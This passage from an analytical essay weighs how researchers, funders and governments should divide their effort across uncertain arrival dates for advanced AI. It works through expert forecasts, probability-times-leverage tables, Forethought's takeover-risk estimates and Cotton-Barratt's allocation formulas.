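Others point to decisions that do depend on the date. Anyone who wants to influence American policy needs to know which administration will be making it. In the forecast that Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would reach the level of top experts in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. Someone who expected it before January 2029 would have good reason to build contacts among Republicans, while for later dates Democrats might matter just as much. The date also matters to a student deciding whether to start a five-year PhD and a funder deciding how fast to spend an endowment. Technical researchers also need to know whether the first very powerful systems will resemble today's, because safety work on current models may not apply to systems that don't.

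Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different decisions. The campaigners' objection is strongest against frequent small updates. Moving a median from mid-2029 to early 2029 should rarely change a career or a law. The AI Futures Project's move to 2027, made in November 2026, could change both if people trust the forecast.

Information about AI's harms and the safeguards against them is also valuable. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends research on how criminals actually use AI, and rules that would reveal more about its failures. Such evidence could help a government judge how much damage to expect and how well its measures would work. Suppose that advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving soon, and that strict measures are equally likely to prevent half the damage or only 5% of it. In the example above, finding out how well the measures work would be worth 3.75. A perfect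 forecast of the date would be worth 5, but nobody can supply one, whereas a government can start testing its safeguards now.

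## How to plan when the arrival date is uncertain

Forecasts made in 2026 for roughly human-level AI differ by more than 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers an April and May survey on when most of the institute's panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey's definition is a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

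The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

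Other forecasters expect something comparable before 2030. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. Toby Ord's median, given in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, is in between, at 2038.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
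| Panel superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | Median 2038 |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six meanings of "timelines", including the first system with a given ability, the first effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. But different milestones can't explain the whole spread. Beating top experts is harder than beating 90% of professionals, yet Lifland and colleagues expect the harder milestone decades earlier than the panel expects the easier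 one.

The panel's dates are probably too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress even more than AI experts had. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The panel was also too cautious about software tasks. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI could complete tasks of 3.4 hours 80% of the time, but METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the panel's survey closed.

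However, Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far. The panel's milestone covers every office job, so it may depend on the slow parts of the economy as well as the fast-moving benchmarks. A planner can reasonably move the panel's dates earlier without moving them all the way to 2027.

### Probability times leverage

Someone deciding which arrival date to prepare for might simply choose the most likely one. That would be a mistake if their work could do far more good on another date. Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true, and the priority of a date is

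priority = probability of the date × leverage on that date

The numbers below are invented. They show the same three probabilities for a safety researcher, who can start work tomorrow, and for a foundation, which needs time to find good projects.

| Arrival | Probability | Researcher's leverage | Researcher's priority | Foundation's leverage | Foundation's priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 12 | 3.0 | 4 | 1.0 |
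| 2035 | 45% | 5 | 2.25 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 2045 | 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.9 |

The researcher should prioritize planning for AI to arrive in 2028, even though 2035 is nearly twice as likely, while the foundation should prioritize planning for 2035. They have the same forecast for when AI will arrive, and their priorities differ only because they can do different things about it.

### Whether early dates have more leverage

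People who recommend focusing on early dates usually give two reasons. The first is that few people will have had time to work on the problem by then, so each additional person matters more. The second is that an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is more likely if AI arrives before anyone is ready, so there is more risk to remove.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, accepts both points but argues that they leave out a lot. It compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research without people: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

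If the arrival date is later, the people trying to make AI go well will have more resources. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. They should also understand the problem better, since researchers have analysed some of the dangers, such as coups carried out with AI, in depth only in the last few years. Slower progress may also create a long period in which funders can pay for AI systems to do safety research, which would make large sums of money much more useful.

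Some of this growth will also reduce how much difference any one person can make. Governments and companies will have had longer to notice the danger, so the world is more likely to deal with it without that person's help.

Forethought's more original point is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. The leverage of work against takeover is therefore a product:

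leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Two contributors to the note, Mia and Will, each estimated the second term by multiplying four probabilities. They set each probability assuming that the world has got through the dangers in the rows above it.

| Chance of | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
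| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values having power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those people thinking clearly and reaching fair bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

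Both contributors to Forethought's estimates expect the future to be worth most if AI arrives around 2035. A sudden arrival in 2027 makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while by 2045 China is more likely to be in the lead, which both contributors consider worse. Preparing for a 2027 arrival is therefore better only if someone could reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more in that case than if AI arrived in 2035. For example, someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would need to cut it by about 1.5 points in 2027. Forethought gives 14% for the 2045 total of one contributor, Mia, but the four factors multiply to 16%.

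Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy specialists may well meet this condition, because they can start at once. It doubts that funders do, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years. For work that aims to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, it tentatively favours planning for AI to arrive around 2045. Such work is useful only if there is no AI takeover, and Forethought thinks the world is more likely to avoid one if AI arrives late.

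The estimates deserve little trust. Forethought says that making them on a different day could easily have put the peak at the early date instead. They also depend on contested values. Will's low figures for good values partly reflect the idea that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much wellbeing they produce, would qualify. A reader who rejects that idea, or who is less confident that American leadership would be better than Chinese, has no reason to accept the peak in 2035. The formula is still useful without the estimates because it shows that a date with high risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on.

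### How to divide work between dates

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned the argument from neglect into a formula more than a decade ago. He compared AI that comes "soon", within 20 years, with AI that comes "later", 20 to 70 years on. Nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe, and the difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. In that situation, he argued, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. An extra year of work therefore helps in proportion to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will do on the problem before they need a solution. Writing S for soon and L for later, the value of extra work on one compared with the other is

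v(S) / v(L) = [p(S) / p(L)] × [n(S) / n(L)] × [r(L) / r(S)]

Here p is the probability of each case, and n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be in that case. People can see more clearly what will help soon than what will help later, so n is usually larger for S.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate three factors. The median answers were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work. By these estimates, which are multiplied together, extra work on early AI is about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on later AI, even though the researchers thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

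His second formula makes the opposite assumption about growth. Suppose work attracts more work, so that anyone who increases the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher for good. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have done so far, h:

v(S) / v(L) = [p(S) / p(L)] × [h(L) / h(S)]

The median estimate for the ratio of past work was 3, which gives 0.66. This makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI, so the growth Forethought describes is enough to reverse the result. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between the two formulas.

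The individual estimates varied so much that the medians don't show most of the disagreement. The first formula gives 0.12 with the lowest answer to each question and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, so an excellent opportunity in one should beat an ordinary opportunity in the other.

If, as he assumes, every doubling of the work on a date adds the same amount of good, a group should split its effort in proportion to the priorities of the dates. The researcher's priorities in the earlier example were 3.0, 2.25 and 0.6, so a community of such researchers should put about 51% of its effort into 2028, 38% into 2035 and 10% into 2045. If they each worked only on the date with the highest priority, they would all work on 2028, and the last few would add almost nothing.

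Cotton-Barratt believed in 2015 that people were probably neglecting early AI. This becomes less true as people act on it, because every new project aimed at early AI increases r(S). Ord suspects that the people who now work on AI risk may already focus too much on early AI, though he admits that nobody knows the full range of work.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord argues that most people should stop trying to decide whether timelines are short or long and adopt broad ones, with substantial probability spread over decades. He notes that intelligent, well-informed people from different fields have disagreed about the date for years, and no one person can judge all their evidence. Someone who settles on a narrow range must believe that nearly everyone outside it sees things less clearly, although among equals that should be true only about half the time.

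Ord points out that the forecasters are themselves very uncertain. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord says that Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later and Erdil has moved his earlier. Ord's own 80% interval runs from three years to 100 years.

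This uncertainty will probably last until AI arrives, so people need to plan for the whole range of dates. They should give more weight to early dates, when the world will be least prepared, but also keep some slow projects going in case AI comes late. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for the chance that AI arrives first.

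The argument from disagreement is weaker than it was when Ord made it. Todd's comparison shows that some forecasters did better than others, and that most erred in the same direction. A planner can therefore give more weight to those who expected fast progress. Doing so shifts the planner's distribution of arrival dates earlier, but the distribution remains wide. Even the most confident forecaster among Lifland and colleagues leaves a 35% chance that AI will not beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

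A wide distribution over arrival dates can also become an excuse, because someone who says that AI might come in 2028 or 2060 can defend almost any plan, including the one they already had. Jurkovic presses people to choose. He argues that if superintelligence could arrive in early 2028, in many cases someone must slow or pause development within six to 12 months to avoid a catastrophe. He thinks most non-technical people in AI safety aren't working on anything that would help in that time. He wants them to lobby AI companies or the Californian government instead, or the federal government if there is a serious enough incident.

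Ord's view allows a person to hold a broad distribution over arrival dates and still spend all their time preparing for one part of it. In the three-date example, the researcher is 75% sure that AI will not arrive in 2028 and is right to prepare for 2028 anyway. The danger in Jurkovic's advice is that too many people will take it, because no one coordinates the overall division of effort and people who read the same forecast in the same week may all change jobs together.

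Mowshowitz suggests that a plan is not good if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. This test is sensible for a government, which can do several things at once. It is too strict for an individual, because a five-year research project would take too long to pass but may still be exactly the work that someone should be doing.

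### What one release should change

Suppose a follower releases a model that comes closer to the frontier than anyone expected. In the earlier update, such news had a likelihood ratio of only 1.02 in favour of early arrival, because some reasons for a narrowing gap suggest early arrival and others suggest late arrival. In the three-date example, that would raise the probability of 2028 from 25% to 25.4%. Researchers should then collectively put 51.8% of their effort into preparing for 2028 instead of 51.3%. For a group of 100, the change equals half of one researcher's effort.

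A more useful calculation is how strong the evidence must be to change the decision. The foundation's priority for 2035 is 2.7 times its priority for 2028, so it should switch only after evidence with a likelihood ratio above 2.7 in favour of 2028. A ratio of 2.7 would raise the probability of 2028 to 47%. Reaching it would take about 50 independent releases with a ratio of 1.02 each, but successive models from the same few companies are not independent. The researcher needs weaker evidence to switch, since a ratio below 0.75 would put 2035 first. METR's report from inside Anthropic may have been strong enough to change decisions like these, but it measured how fast a leader was progressing, not the gap between systems.

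A narrower gap could also affect leverage, by making it more likely that China will be ahead when advanced AI arrives. Mia's estimates allow a rough check. For 2035, they give China a 30% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome every rival, and the United States a 55% chance. Extreme concentration of power follows in about 50% of the Chinese cases and 10% of the American ones:

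0.30 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 20.5%

If the news moved five percentage points from the United States to China, the total would rise to 22.5%, so the chance of avoiding this outcome would fall from 79.5% to 77.5%. The leverage of preventing a takeover in 2035 would then fall by about 2.5%. That drop is still far too small to change which date the foundation should prepare for.

A narrowing gap between AI systems may be more relevant to the choice between projects than to the expected arrival date, which a planner could leave unchanged. Filters on a closed model do less good if an open-weight equivalent is four months away, but screening orders for synthetic DNA is useful whichever model a criminal has. A growing AI safety community in China, which Forethought values mainly on longer timelines, also becomes more useful if Chinese companies are already close to the frontier.

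### Changing a forecast and changing a plan

A forecaster can easily revise a probability, and should do so whenever there is new evidence. But changing a plan may mean abandoning half-finished work, moving house or breaking promises to colleagues, so it makes sense only when the advantage of a different option outweighs the disruption of switching.

Forecasts have been changing much faster than most plans could. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI forecasts to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates during 2026. Lifland and colleagues barely changed their forecasts in August 2026, then moved them much earlier in November. Someone who began a three-year project in 2025 because AI seemed further away would have had reason to doubt that reasoning before the project was half finished.

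One way to avoid constant replanning is to decide beforehand what would justify a change. *Consider chilling out in 2028* makes a proposal of this kind and compares it to a "stop loss order", an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a certain level. A stop loss order has an exact price, but the proposal applies if 2028 feels "basically like it does today", which its author admits he cannot define precisely. A government could use a measurable trigger, for instance by reviewing its cyber defences when an open-weight model first completes a particular held-out test, rather than whenever a new model makes headlines.

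### When a few months of lag matter

A difference of a few months in the lag matters mainly for decisions that take or cover a few months. The table compares a lag of four months with one of seven, the two ends of AISI's July range for cyber capabilities. The time spans are typical ones, chosen for illustration.

| Decision | Time it takes or covers | Effect of a four-month lag instead of seven |
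|---|---|---|
| Fixing software flaws that a new closed model can find | Weeks to months | Large, because attackers may have a similar model three months sooner |
| Giving defenders a model before its general release | Weeks to months | Large, because the head start uses up more of the available time |
| A pause by the leading American companies alone | Months | Large, because followers would draw level sooner |
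| A new law on AI | One to three years | Small, because open-weight models will probably have caught up before it takes effect |
| A PhD or a vaccine factory | Four years or more | Almost none |
| Saving for retirement | Decades | None |

Catch-up time also matters to anyone who follows Jurkovic's advice and asks American companies to pause without government involvement, because it limits how long the companies could stop without losing their lead. Suppose followers are 8 points behind on the ECI and continue to gain 14 points a year while the leaders stop. They would draw level after about seven months and be 6 points ahead after a year. If the gap were 5 points, they would draw level in a little over four months. Followers that learn from the leaders' models would probably slow down once there was nothing new to copy, so these figures are closer to the shortest likely times.

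An international agreement would make the exact lag less important. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and deliberately lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. It would hardly matter over 14 years whether the followers started four months behind or seven. The plan depends much more on whether their governments agree to stop at the same point.
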